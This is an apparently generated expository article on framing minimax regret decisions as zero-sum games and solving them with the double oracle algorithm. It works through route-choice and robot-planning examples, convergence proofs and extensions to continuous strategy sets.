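# Solving Minimax Regret Problems as Zero-Sum Games Between a Policy Learner and an Adversarial Environment Chooser

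## How a minimax regret problem becomes a zero-sum game

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible states of the world. An option's regret in a given state is how far its result falls short of the best result available in that state. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest. The rule grew out of mathematical statistics in the mid-twentieth century. Operations researchers have since applied it to problems such as routing under uncertain travel costs, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial, error and reward, apply it to whole courses of action.

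The minimax regret rule can also be described as a game in which the agent chooses how to act to minimize regret, and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses the state of the world to maximize it. Nature's gain equals the agent's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The opponent is a device for finding the worst case and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. With the problem in this form, we can use theorems and algorithms from game theory, such as double oracle, which solves a large game by starting with a small one and adding good replies to it.

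### Policies, environments and regret

A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. An environment, written z, is one setting of everything the agent does not know: travel costs, the chance that an action succeeds, the layout of a maze. The return r(π, z) is the expected total reward of the policy in that environment. The regret of the policy there is

regret(π, z) = max over π′ of r(π′, z) − r(π, z).

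The maximum is over all permitted policies π′, so regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal in z. The comparison policy π′ is chosen with knowledge of z, while the agent must choose π beforehand. A minimax regret policy minimizes the maximum of regret(π, z) over all environments.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) apply these definitions to wildlife rangers in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*. In their model, π is a patrol plan, z describes how poachers behave, and the return is the expected amount of wildlife at the end of the planning period. They call this the max-regret game, shortened here to "regret game".

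*A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2016) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, which can be read as a choice between two routes. Route 1 costs between 5 and 10, and route 2 costs between 7 and 12. The two costs vary independently, and the return of a route is minus its cost. Regret is largest when each cost is at one end of its range, so it is enough to consider the four environments that combine these extremes.

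| Cost of route 1, cost of route 2 | Lowest cost | Regret of route 1 | Regret of route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 12) | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| (10, 7) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 7) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 12) | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Route 1 can leave the agent at most 3 worse off than the best route would, while route 2 can leave it 7 worse off. If the agent must commit to one route, minimax regret selects route 1, which has a worst-case regret of 3.

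### From Wald's rule to Savage's

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the minimax idea to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald treated a statistician as someone who must act, for instance by accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and whose loss depends on the unknown truth. Without a probability distribution over the possible truths, he thought it reasonable to choose the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss. Wald knew the work of John von Neumann, who had proved the central theorem on zero-sum games in 1928. After von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, Wald recast the statistician's problem as a zero-sum game in which nature picks the true distribution.

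Wald's loss was negative income, so his rule amounts to maximin return, which means choosing the policy whose worst return is highest. The version based on regret came from Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; revised from the 1954 edition), he instead measured the gap between the income a person gets and the income that person could have had by knowing the state of the world. He called this gap "loss" because he found the word "regret" too "charged with emotion", but later authors mostly call it regret.

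Savage gave Wald much of the credit for minimax regret because, in the problems Wald regarded as typical, minimax regret and maximin return agree. In those problems, the best attainable income is zero in every state. The two rules also agree whenever the best achievable return is the same number V in every environment. Then regret(π, z) = V − r(π, z), so the worst regret of π equals V minus its worst return, and minimising the worst regret is the same as maximising the worst return. The argument also covers an agent that randomises, with expected returns in place of returns.

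In the route example, the lowest cost varies from 5 to 10 between environments, and the two criteria evaluate the agent differently. Under maximin return, nature sets the costs high, to (10, 12), and the agent takes route 1 at a cost of 10. Route 1 is the right choice in that environment, so the agent has zero regret even though its return is the lowest nature can force.

Savage argued against maximin return with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit whatever its condition. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Maximin return leads the owner to throw the ladder away, which limits the loss to 1. Suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free. If it is defective, no plan can return more than −1, and unless the test is perfect, the only plan that guarantees −1 is to throw the ladder away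 whatever the result. The owner therefore discards it no matter how many tests it passes, which Savage thought absurd. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. A good test lets the owner reduce both risks.

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, chose regret for much the same reason. Their agent has to form a belief about a yes-or-no question from data of unknown quality. Under maximin return, nature would supply worthless data and the agent would ignore it. Regret penalises the agent for ignoring data that might have been good. However, Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw that Savage found in maximin return, as Sadler (2015) notes in *Minimax and the value of information*.

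### Randomising, and the minimax theorem

The lowest worst-case regret that a fixed route can achieve is 3. The agent can lower its worst-case expected regret by choosing its route at random. If it takes route 1 with probability p, its expected regret is 3p in environment (10, 7) and 7(1 − p) in environment (5, 12). The first increases with p and the second decreases, and both equal 2.1 at p = 0.7. At that probability, expected regret in the other two environments is only 0.6, so the agent's expected regret is at most 2.1 whatever the costs are.

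In game theory, a pure strategy is a single definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Here the agent's pure strategies are policies, and nature's are environments. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability.

Nature can randomise too. Suppose it chooses (5, 12) with probability 0.3 and (10, 7) with probability 0.7. Route 1 then has expected regret 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and route 2 has 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, so no policy, randomised or not, does better against this mixture. The agent also has a mixture that keeps expected regret to at most 2.1, whatever nature does. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, and 2.1 is the value of the game.

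Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a meeting point exists in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write σ for a mixture of policies and μ for a mixture of environments. Then

min over σ of max over μ of expected regret = max over μ of min over σ of expected regret.

The left side is the smallest regret the agent can guarantee, and the right side is the largest regret nature can force. The route example has infinitely many environments because each cost can take any value in its range. But Gilbert and Spanjaard show that nature always has a best reply with every cost at one end of its range, so the game is effectively finite. Other infinite games need extra conditions, typically that both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous.

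The equality depends on mixed strategies. With pure strategies only, the agent can guarantee a regret of at most 3, but nature cannot force any regret, because an agent that knows which environment it faces takes the better route. Outside the trivial case where one policy is optimal in every environment, at least one player has to randomise in equilibrium. To see why, suppose that a policy π and an environment z form an equilibrium in pure strategies. Since π is a best reply to z, it is optimal there and its regret is zero. Since z is a best reply to π, no environment gives π a larger regret. So π is optimal in every environment.

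The player who randomizes need not be the agent. In the simplest version of the game in Che and colleagues' paper, the agent sees one signal, whose accuracy may lie anywhere between 1/2 (a coin toss) and 1 (certainty). The agent would have no regret if nature always supplied perfect signals, which it would believe completely, or always supplied useless ones, after which it would stay at 1/2. In equilibrium, nature uses each extreme half of the time, and the agent moves to a belief of 3/4 in whatever the signal favours. Its regret, measured as the squared distance from the belief of someone who knows the accuracy, is 1/16 in both cases. The agent doesn't need to randomize because it can choose an intermediate belief.

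Savage works through a case in which the agent can also gather evidence. There are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The agent must name the denomination of the odd coin, with a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer, and may first pay 1 to look at one coin. Guessing without looking, with equal probability for each answer, gives an expected regret of 4. A better policy is to look at a coin chosen at random and name the other denomination. This answer is wrong only when the agent has picked the odd coin, which happens one time in three, so expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state. To prove that no policy has a lower maximum expected regret, Savage gave equal weight to the six possible arrangements and checked that every pure policy has an average regret of at least 1 + 8/3. These equal weights are a mixed strategy for nature, used here only for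 the proof.

He also added a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The agent can't influence either, so both cancel out of regret. If the agent maximized its worst-case return instead, it would answer "penny" every time without looking, because the worst cases all include the tax.

### Solving a small game by linear programming

For a small game, a computer can find the equilibrium with a linear program, which is the problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two routes, and let v be an upper limit on expected regret. The agent's program is:

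- minimise v
- subject to v ≥ 3p₁, for environment (10, 7)
- v ≥ 7p₂, for environment (5, 12)
- v ≥ 2p₂, for environments (5, 7) and (10, 12)
- p₁ + p₂ = 1, with neither negative.

The solution is p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.3 and v = 2.1. Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint. Here the dual is nature's problem, and its solution puts weight 0.7 on (10, 7), 0.3 on (5, 12) and 0 on the rest. The two programs have the same optimal value, and this equality gives one proof of the minimax theorem.

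The program can be too large to write out, because it needs a variable for every policy and a constraint for every environment. Even a modest road network has far too many routes to list.

### What the game solves, and what it only bounds

The figures 2.1 and 3 are for different problems. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, distinguish the two problems by what the adversary knows. In the deterministic problem, the agent commits to one solution, and the adversary sees it before choosing costs. In the randomised problem, which is solved by solving the regret game, the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not which solution is drawn.

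The value of the game is a lower bound for the deterministic problem. A fixed policy is a mixture with all its weight on one policy, so allowing mixtures can never raise the minimum. For any mixture of environments, optimal or not, the lowest expected regret that a policy can achieve against it is also a lower bound on every fixed policy's worst-case regret. With equal weights on (5, 12) and (10, 7), route 1 has expected regret 1.5 and route 2 has 3.5, so the bound is 1.5. Nature's equilibrium mixture raises the bound to 2.1, the highest this method can reach, which is still below the true deterministic value of 3.

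Mastin and colleagues prove that the randomised value is at least half the deterministic value when each cost varies independently within an interval, and at least 1/k of it when there are k possible environments. Both bounds are tight. The 1/k bound is reached, for example, when the agent must choose one of k items and, in each of the k environments, a different item costs 1 and the others cost nothing. Any fixed choice then has a worst-case regret of 1, while a uniformly random choice has an expected regret of 1/k in every environment.

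Randomising also makes the computation easier. Mastin and colleagues show that, for both kinds of uncertainty, the randomised problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the ordinary problem with known costs can. Most of the deterministic versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

The drawback of randomising is that the regret of 2.1 is an average over the agent's own draws. In environment (5, 12), the agent has a 30 per cent chance of taking route 2 and having a regret of 7. An agent that always took route 1 would never have a regret above 3. Mastin and colleagues consider the randomised model the better fit for many applications, because in reality costs do not respond to the chosen solution, but they add that its user must tolerate higher variance. Someone who will make the journey once and cares about regret on the day may reasonably prefer the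 fixed route.

### Why the two players face different problems

An algorithm that builds a large game piece by piece must find each player's best reply to a mixture of the other's strategies. In a regret game, the two players' best replies require quite different searches.

Start with the agent. Suppose that nature plays environment z with probability μ(z), and write V(z) for the best return achievable in z. The expected regret of a policy π is

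Σ μ(z) V(z) − Σ μ(z) r(π, z).

The first sum, the benchmark, does not contain π, so minimising expected regret means maximising expected return. This is an ordinary planning problem. With travel costs, it is simpler still because a route's expected cost depends only on average costs. Against nature's mixture of 0.3 and 0.7, both routes cost 8.5 on average, so the agent is indifferent between them.

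Nature has no such shortcut. Against a mixture that gives policy π probability σ(π), it must solve

max over z and π′ of [ r(π′, z) − Σ σ(π) r(π, z) ].

Changing z changes the agent's return and may also change the best policy. Xu and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to minimax regret in reinforcement learning, because each candidate environment requires solving a new optimisation problem. Their procedure for nature therefore searches for an environment and a comparison policy together.

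Nature can miss the maximum regret if it looks only for environments in which the agent does badly, as the route example shows. Against the 0.7 and 0.3 mixture, the environment with the highest expected cost is (10, 12), at 10.6, but its regret is only 0.6. To maximize regret, nature can choose each route in turn as the comparison, setting that route's cost as low as possible and the other's as high as possible. This gives (5, 12) for route 1 and (10, 7) for route 2, each with a regret of 2.1. Interval costs have enough structure for algorithms to use this method on large networks. However, Mastin and colleagues prove that if the possible costs form a general convex set, finding the maximum regret of a given strategy is NP-hard even when the ordinary problem is easy.

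The benchmark in the first sum, Σ μ(z) V(z), is the average of each environment's optimum, rather than the optimum against the average environment. For nature's equilibrium mixture, the average of the lowest costs is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4, and the agent's 8.5 exceeds that by 2.1, which is its expected regret. The best single route against the same mixture costs 8.5, so the agent would have no regret if that were the benchmark. The average costs, (8.5, 8.5), are themselves a permitted environment, and every route has zero regret in it. Nature can force regret in this game because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and averaging the environments into one removes that uncertainty.

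Savage also examined the alternative benchmark. He showed that regret measured against it never exceeds expected regret, and that the agent's minimax problem stays the same, because nature can put all its weight on one environment, where the two measures coincide. However, the game's maximin and minimax values now differ. The agent can play the optimal policy against any mixture that nature announces and have zero regret, so nature can guarantee only zero, while the agent can still guarantee only 2.1. An algorithm that used this benchmark would therefore always report a lower bound of zero.

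### The objection from irrelevant options

Regret compares a policy with the best permitted alternative, so it depends on which alternatives are permitted. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding an option can change which of the old options is chosen, even if nobody takes the new one.

To see this with the two routes, suppose that only the environments (5, 12) and (10, 7) can occur, and that a third route opens, which costs 30 in the first and 1 in the second. The lowest cost in the second environment falls from 7 to 1. Route 1 now has regrets of 0 and 9, route 2 has 7 and 6, and route 3 has 25 and 0. The best fixed choice switches from route 1 to route 2, even though the costs of both routes are unchanged. The best randomised choice also shifts towards route 2, with the probability of taking route 1 dropping from 0.7 to 0.1 and route 3 never being used.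 Maximin return avoids this problem because a route's worst return does not depend on which other routes are available.

Savage accepted the example but denied that it was fatal. He agreed that it would be absurd to claim that minimax regret picks out the best option, and claimed only that it is a "sometimes practical rule of thumb" for situations in which "best" has no workable meaning. He added that a stable ranking should at least respect the sure-thing principle, which says that a person who prefers one option whether or not an event happens should prefer it outright. A stable ranking that respects this principle in effect assigns personal probabilities to the environments, and someone who can do that does not need minimax regret. Maximin return ranks options stably but violates the sure-thing principle. Stoye (2011) later described the common criteria of statistical decision theory in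 a shared axiomatic framework, so that they can be compared by the conditions they satisfy.

The reply concedes a lot, and Savage had other reservations. If offered an even bet on whether car engines would be obsolete within a couple of decades, a follower of the rule would toss a coin to pick a side, although almost everyone at the time would have thought one side a sound investment. Savage found the rule easiest to defend when the minimax value is small compared with what other choices put at risk. In the preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

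Chernoff's objection is therefore a problem for minimax regret as an account of rational preference. The objection has less force when the set of permitted policies is fixed in advance, as when an engineer specifies which paths a robot can follow. It still matters in practice, because a worst-case regret of 3 means little without the list of policies it was measured against, and regrets measured against different lists are not comparable.

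## A robot avoiding hidden sensors: the original double oracle method

The double oracle method avoids listing every policy and environment in advance. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for robots playing laser tag at Carnegie Mellon University. A robot has a map of a building and must reach a goal, while an adversary watches for it with fixed sensors such as surveillance cameras. The robot knows where a sensor could be placed and what area it would cover from there. It can't detect the sensors, so it learns nothing on the way that would make it change its route.

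If the robot always took the same route, the adversary would watch that route, so the robot has to randomise, and so does the adversary. In one version of the problem, the adversary has a single sensor that can be put in four places and face eight directions, giving 32 placements. In equilibrium, the robot mixes several routes, and the adversary puts 99 per cent of its probability on just four placements, with weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11. A method that could find those four placements and the few routes in the robot's mix would have little need to consider the rest.

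McMahan and colleagues model the building as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, positions on a grid), the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for every action in every state. Each sensor placement determines all of these costs, which together form a cost vector. The robot picks a policy, the adversary picks a cost vector, and the robot incurs the expected total cost.

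The payoff is therefore cost, not regret, and the solution is a maximin return policy. For example, if every route to the goal passes through one doorway, the adversary gains by watching it, but the extra cost would cancel out when we calculate regret, like the tax in Savage's coin problem. To turn the problem into a regret game, we can subtract the cost of the cheapest route under each sensor placement from the cost of every route under that placement.

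The same algorithm solves both versions. It needs only a zero-sum game and a best-response oracle for each player, a procedure that returns a best pure strategy against any given mixture of the opponent's strategies. The adversary can also be hypothetical. McMahan and colleagues describe a contest for welding robots in which any of three judges can reject an entry. One judge cares about speed, another about power consumption and the third about precision. With the judges as the adversary's three pure strategies, the algorithm finds the policy whose lowest score is as high as possible.

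The assumption that the robot can't see the sensors is more restrictive. Without it, the robot could check whether a corridor was being watched before entering, and the problem would become a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve. McMahan and colleagues' method can't plan such checks.

### From one oracle to two

The robot problem has a linear program of manageable size that doesn't require a list of routes. A policy's expected cost depends only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. Mixing policies averages these frequencies, so the program needs one variable for each pair of state and action instead of one for each policy. On the finest map in the experiments, which has 269 by 226 cells and 16 directions of movement, the program still has about 970,000 variables.

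A general solver is slow on programs of this size, but if the costs are known, a shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost route. McMahan and colleagues first use this in a single oracle algorithm. The robot starts with an empty list of routes, while the adversary has all its placements from the start. In each round, the algorithm finds the lowest-cost route against the adversary's current mixture, adds it to the list, and solves the game again to get a new mixture. It stops when the route it finds is already on the list. The algorithm applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting up large linear programs.

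The single oracle algorithm has to store every cost vector. With two sensors and 100 possible positions, there are 4,950 pairs of positions. If being seen by two sensors is no worse than being seen by one, the cost vector for a pair isn't the sum of the vectors for its two positions, so each pair needs its own. On the finest map, 32 cost vectors took up about 236 megabytes, and at that rate 4,950 would need about 36 gigabytes. The test computer had half a gigabyte. The double oracle algorithm therefore builds up the adversary's list of cost vectors gradually too.

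### The algorithm, step by step

In the regret game, each player's population is the set of strategies found so far for that player, and the restricted game is the game limited to these two populations. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with any one policy and any one environment.
2. Solve the restricted game by linear programming. The solution is a mixture σ of policies and a mixture μ of environments.
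3. Use the agent's oracle to find a policy with the lowest expected regret against μ, searching all permitted policies. Call that regret ℓ.
4. Use nature's oracle to find an environment in which σ has the highest expected regret, searching all environments. Call that regret u.
5. Stop if both replies are already in the populations, or if the lowest u so far exceeds the highest ℓ so far by no more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise add the replies to the populations and return to step 2.

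The value of the full game lies between ℓ and u. No policy has an expected regret below ℓ when nature plays μ. The agent can keep its expected regret to at most u by playing σ, whatever nature does. The value of the restricted game can be higher or lower than that of the full game, because each player is missing some options.

As an example, take three policies and three environments with these regrets:

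| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the agent had to commit to one policy, it would choose C, whose worst regret is 4. Double oracle, started from policy A and environment 1, takes five rounds:

| Round | Populations | Agent's mixture | Nature's mixture | Restricted value | New ℓ | New u | Best bounds so far |
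|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A; 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 and 6 |
| 2 | A; 1, 2 | A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 and 6 |
| 3 | A, B; 1, 2 | half A, half B | half 1, half 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | A, B; 1, 2, 3 | half A, half B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | A, B, C; 1, 2, 3 | 0.4 A, 0.4 B, 0.2 C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |

In round 1, A is optimal in environment 1, so the agent finds no better policy. Nature finds environment 2, where A has a regret of 6. In round 2, the agent's only policy is still A, so nature plays environment 2 and the agent's oracle returns B. The agent lowers its regret to 3 in environments 1 and 2 by mixing A and B equally. Nature's oracle then finds environment 3, where both policies have a regret of 4.

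In round 4, nature plays environment 3 with certainty, which is its best choice against an agent limited to A and B. In the full game, however, the agent can reply with C and have no regret, so the newest lower bound drops from 3 to 0, even though we already know from round 3 that nature can force a regret of 3.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, McMahan (2006) deals with this by keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound so far, and returning the strategies that achieved them. A user who interrupts the algorithm in round 4 then learns that the value is between 3 and 4. With only the newest bounds, the user would learn that it is between 0 and 4.

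In round 5, the agent's mixture has an expected regret of 3.2 in every environment. In environment 1, for example, it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. The matrix is symmetric, so every policy also has an expected regret of 3.2 against nature's mixture, and neither player can gain by deviating. Randomising has lowered the agent's worst-case expected regret from 4 to 3.2.

This game is so small that the algorithm uses all of it, so it saves no work. But suppose there were a thousand more policies, each with a regret of 5 in every environment. In every round above, one of the original policies does better than these against nature's mixture, so the algorithm would take the same five rounds and never add any of the thousand. McMahan and colleagues expected that it would likewise never add robot routes with loops or long detours.

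### Why it stops at an equilibrium

In a finite game, every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. With m policies and n environments, the populations start with one strategy each, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can add a strategy, and the algorithm stops by round m + n − 1. The example takes five rounds, the maximum, because each round before the last adds only one strategy.

If both oracles return strategies already in the populations, the final mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Let v be the value of the restricted game. Since σ and μ are an equilibrium of that game, no policy in the agent's population has an expected regret below v against μ. The oracle's reply is in that population, so ℓ is at least v. The oracle could also have chosen any policy in σ, each of which has an expected regret of v against μ, so ℓ is at most v. Therefore ℓ = v, and the same argument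 for nature gives u = v. The value of the full game lies between ℓ and u, so it is also v. The agent guarantees an expected regret of at most v by playing σ, and nature forces at least v by playing μ.

This proof only works if the oracles search the full sets of strategies. If nature's oracle failed to find environment 3 in the example, the algorithm would stop in round 3 and report a regret of 3, even though the agent's mixture can have a regret of 4.

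The limit of m + n − 1 rounds is too large to be much use when m is the number of routes through a building. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description. According to *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), useful limits for games in general are still hard to obtain.

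### Stopping early

In a large game, it is usually enough to get close to an equilibrium. Suppose that the current mixtures σ and μ give an expected regret of v, and that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The agent's worst-case expected regret is then within 2ε of the lowest achievable, which is the value of the full game, v*. The proof has two steps:

- Nature can gain at most ε, so the worst-case regret of σ is at most v + ε.
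- The agent can gain at most ε, so its best reply to μ has a regret of at least v − ε. That regret is a lower bound on v*, so v is at most v* + ε.

Together, these put the worst-case regret of σ at no more than v* + 2ε.

The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Suppose there are two environments and three policies, with regrets of (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 3). The value of the game is 1, which the agent secures by mixing the first two policies equally. If the agent instead plays the third policy while nature mixes the environments equally, expected regret is 2. The agent could lower it by 1 by switching to either of the other policies, and nature could raise it by 1 by switching to the second environment, so ε is 1. The third policy's worst-case regret is 3, which exceeds the value by 2ε.

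The bounds from steps 3 and 4 guarantee more directly that a mixture with worst-case regret u is within u − ℓ of optimal, since the value is at least ℓ. This gap, called exploitability, is the sum of nature's possible gain, u − v, and the agent's, v − ℓ. It is zero at an equilibrium. In round 3 of the example, the agent's mixture is guaranteed to be within 1 of optimal, and the true shortfall is 0.8.

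Some programs use a weaker test. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes the usual rule as stopping when the value of the restricted game changes by less than a threshold between rounds. This rule can fail badly in rock-paper-scissors, for example. Let nature's move be the environment and the agent's return be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The best possible return is 1 in every environment, so regret is 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and 2 for a loss.

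Both players start with rock. The restricted value is 1, and both oracles return paper. In the second round, both players choose paper from their two options, and the value is again 1. The rule would end the search here, leaving an agent that always plays paper and so always loses to scissors. But the bounds are still 0 and 2, so the search is not over. One more round adds scissors for both players, and they reach the equilibrium, where they play each option with probability one third.

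### Run times on the robot problem

McMahan and colleagues tested their algorithms on a map of Rangos Hall, a room at Carnegie Mellon, with tables and boxes as obstacles. They divided the map into cells between 10 and 50 centimetres wide. The robot was penalised for the distance it travelled and for every cell it crossed in view of a sensor. The penalty per cell fell from 20 next to the sensor to 10 at the edge of its range. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and the adversary's oracle checked every possible sensor placement. For comparison, they gave the linear program for the whole problem to CPLEX, a commercial solver.

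| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program, seconds | Double oracle, seconds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

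On problem E, double oracle took 18 seconds and the linear program took almost two and a half hours. This comparison somewhat overstates double oracle's advantage, because CPLEX ran short of memory on problems C, D and E, and the double oracle times leave out the overhead of calling the solver. Problems A and B are a fairer test, and double oracle was about 30 times as fast on A and about 12 times as fast on B.

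The number of rounds barely depended on the size of the map. Problems A, D and G all have 32 placements, and they took 15, 14 and 15 rounds, even though G's grid has 25 times as many cells as A's. Each round took longer on a larger map because the robot's oracle had more cells to search, and calls to that oracle took up at least 90 per cent of the running time. More placements meant more rounds, but even problem B, with 328 placements, took only 47 rounds, so the method brought in at most 48 of them.

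Double oracle also beat the single oracle algorithm on all seven problems, by the widest margin where there were many placements. McMahan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it tends to use mixtures with small support, so it handles fewer cost vectors. The largest test still had far fewer placements than the 4,950 pairs of sensors that motivated the second oracle, and at that scale, checking every placement in every round would take substantial computation.

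In his thesis, McMahan says the main weakness of the basic algorithm is that its populations keep growing. In Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, each strategy takes about 7 megabytes, so memory soon limits how many rounds the algorithm can run. His modified version keeps 55 strategies for each player. It discards those that have had little weight in recent solutions and replaces them with a single weighted average.

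McMahan also found that some best responses are more useful than others. If the opponent's current mixture never makes a certain move, a strategy can prescribe anything after that move and still be a best response. It may then be worthless in later rounds, when the opponent does make the move. McMahan therefore computes the best response to a slightly altered mixture that gives every move at least a small probability.

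### When the strategy sets are infinite

The proof of termination works only if there are finitely many strategies. In Xu and colleagues' patrol problem, for example, each unknown feature of the poachers' behaviour can take any value in a range, so nature's oracle could keep returning new environments forever.

An infinite game may not have an equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player uses, the other can name a number so large that it almost always wins, so no pair of mixtures is stable. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. For strategies described by a finite list of numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. Glicksberg's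 proof matches each pair of mixtures with the set of best replies to it, and shows that some pair belongs to its own set of best replies and is therefore an equilibrium. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games follows from this result.

A regret game meets these conditions whenever the strategy sets are compact and the return r(π, z) is continuous. Regret is V(z) − r(π, z), where V(z) is the best return achievable in z. If a small change in z changes every policy's return by at most δ, it also changes the best return by at most δ, so V is continuous, and therefore regret is too.

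*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) showed that double oracle works under the same conditions. The algorithm is unchanged. Each restricted game is still finite, so linear programming can solve it, and the algorithm stops when u − ℓ is within the tolerance. The paper proved that with any tolerance above zero, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and returns mixtures with finite support. With a tolerance of zero, it may run forever, but the sequence of mixtures always has a convergent subsequence, and every such subsequence converges to an equilibrium.

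In the proof for nature, let R(σ, z) be the expected regret of a mixture σ in environment z. By compactness, there is a subsequence of rounds along which the agent's mixtures σ₁, σ₂, … converge to a limit σ*, nature's mixtures converge to μ*, and nature's best replies converge to an environment ẑ. Let v* be the expected regret of σ* against μ*.

- Once an environment has entered the population, every later σᵢ keeps the regret there to at most the value of the restricted game. In the limit, R(σ*, z) ≤ v* for every environment z that ever enters.
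- Nature's best replies all enter the population, and ẑ is their limit. By continuity, R(σ*, ẑ) ≤ v* too.
- Each reply was at least as good for nature as any other environment. In the limit, R(σ*, z) ≤ R(σ*, ẑ) for every environment z, including those that never enter.

So R(σ*, z) ≤ v* for every z, and nature can't gain by deviating from μ*. By the same argument, the agent can't gain by deviating from σ*. The argument also shows that u and ℓ both approach v* along the subsequence, so the gap between them eventually falls below any positive tolerance.

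The theorem refers to subsequences because the mixtures may never converge. If every policy had an exact duplicate, the agent's oracle could alternate between the two sets forever without changing the regret. The gap between the newest bounds also doesn't have to shrink steadily. Adam and colleagues note that this can happen even in finite games, as in the example above, where the gaps are 6, 6, 1, 4 and 0.

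The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds needed, and Adam and colleagues left the speed of convergence as an open problem. In their experiments, double oracle converged faster than fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In one game on an interval, double oracle converged to a mixture of four points, while fictitious play produced a continuous distribution with peaks at the same four points.

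The starting strategies strongly affected how fast the algorithm converged in the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. With three battlefields, it converged much faster from the strategies that send all of a player's forces to one battlefield than from a random division. In the version that Adam and colleagues used, the optimal strategies they found lie on a regular grid. The best replies to strategies on the grid are also on it, so the algorithm stays on the grid if it starts there but may never reach it from elsewhere.

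Many regret problems give the agent a finite but enormous set of routes and nature a continuous range of costs. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) extends double oracle to games with this structure, but the payoff is ordinary return, such as the negative of the distance travelled, rather than regret. With exact oracles, the extension adds little to the theorem of Adam and colleagues, because every finite set is compact.

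The more useful part deals with approximate oracles, whose replies can be worse than the best reply by up to ε₁ for the first player and ε₂ for the second. The algorithm adds a reply only if it improves on the value of the restricted game. If neither player's reply improves on it, the first player could gain at most ε₁ by deviating and the second at most ε₂. By the argument for the 2ε bound, each player's guarantee is then within ε₁ + ε₂ of optimal.

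The same reasoning applies to regret, provided that ε₁ and ε₂ are known. The value for nature is harder to determine because nature has the harder search problem. If its oracle misses the worst environment, or underestimates the best return there, u is too low and the agent's mixture looks safer than it is. This can happen in the patrol problem that Xu and colleagues study, because both of their oracles learn their replies by reinforcement learning.

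## Choosing a route when travel costs are uncertain

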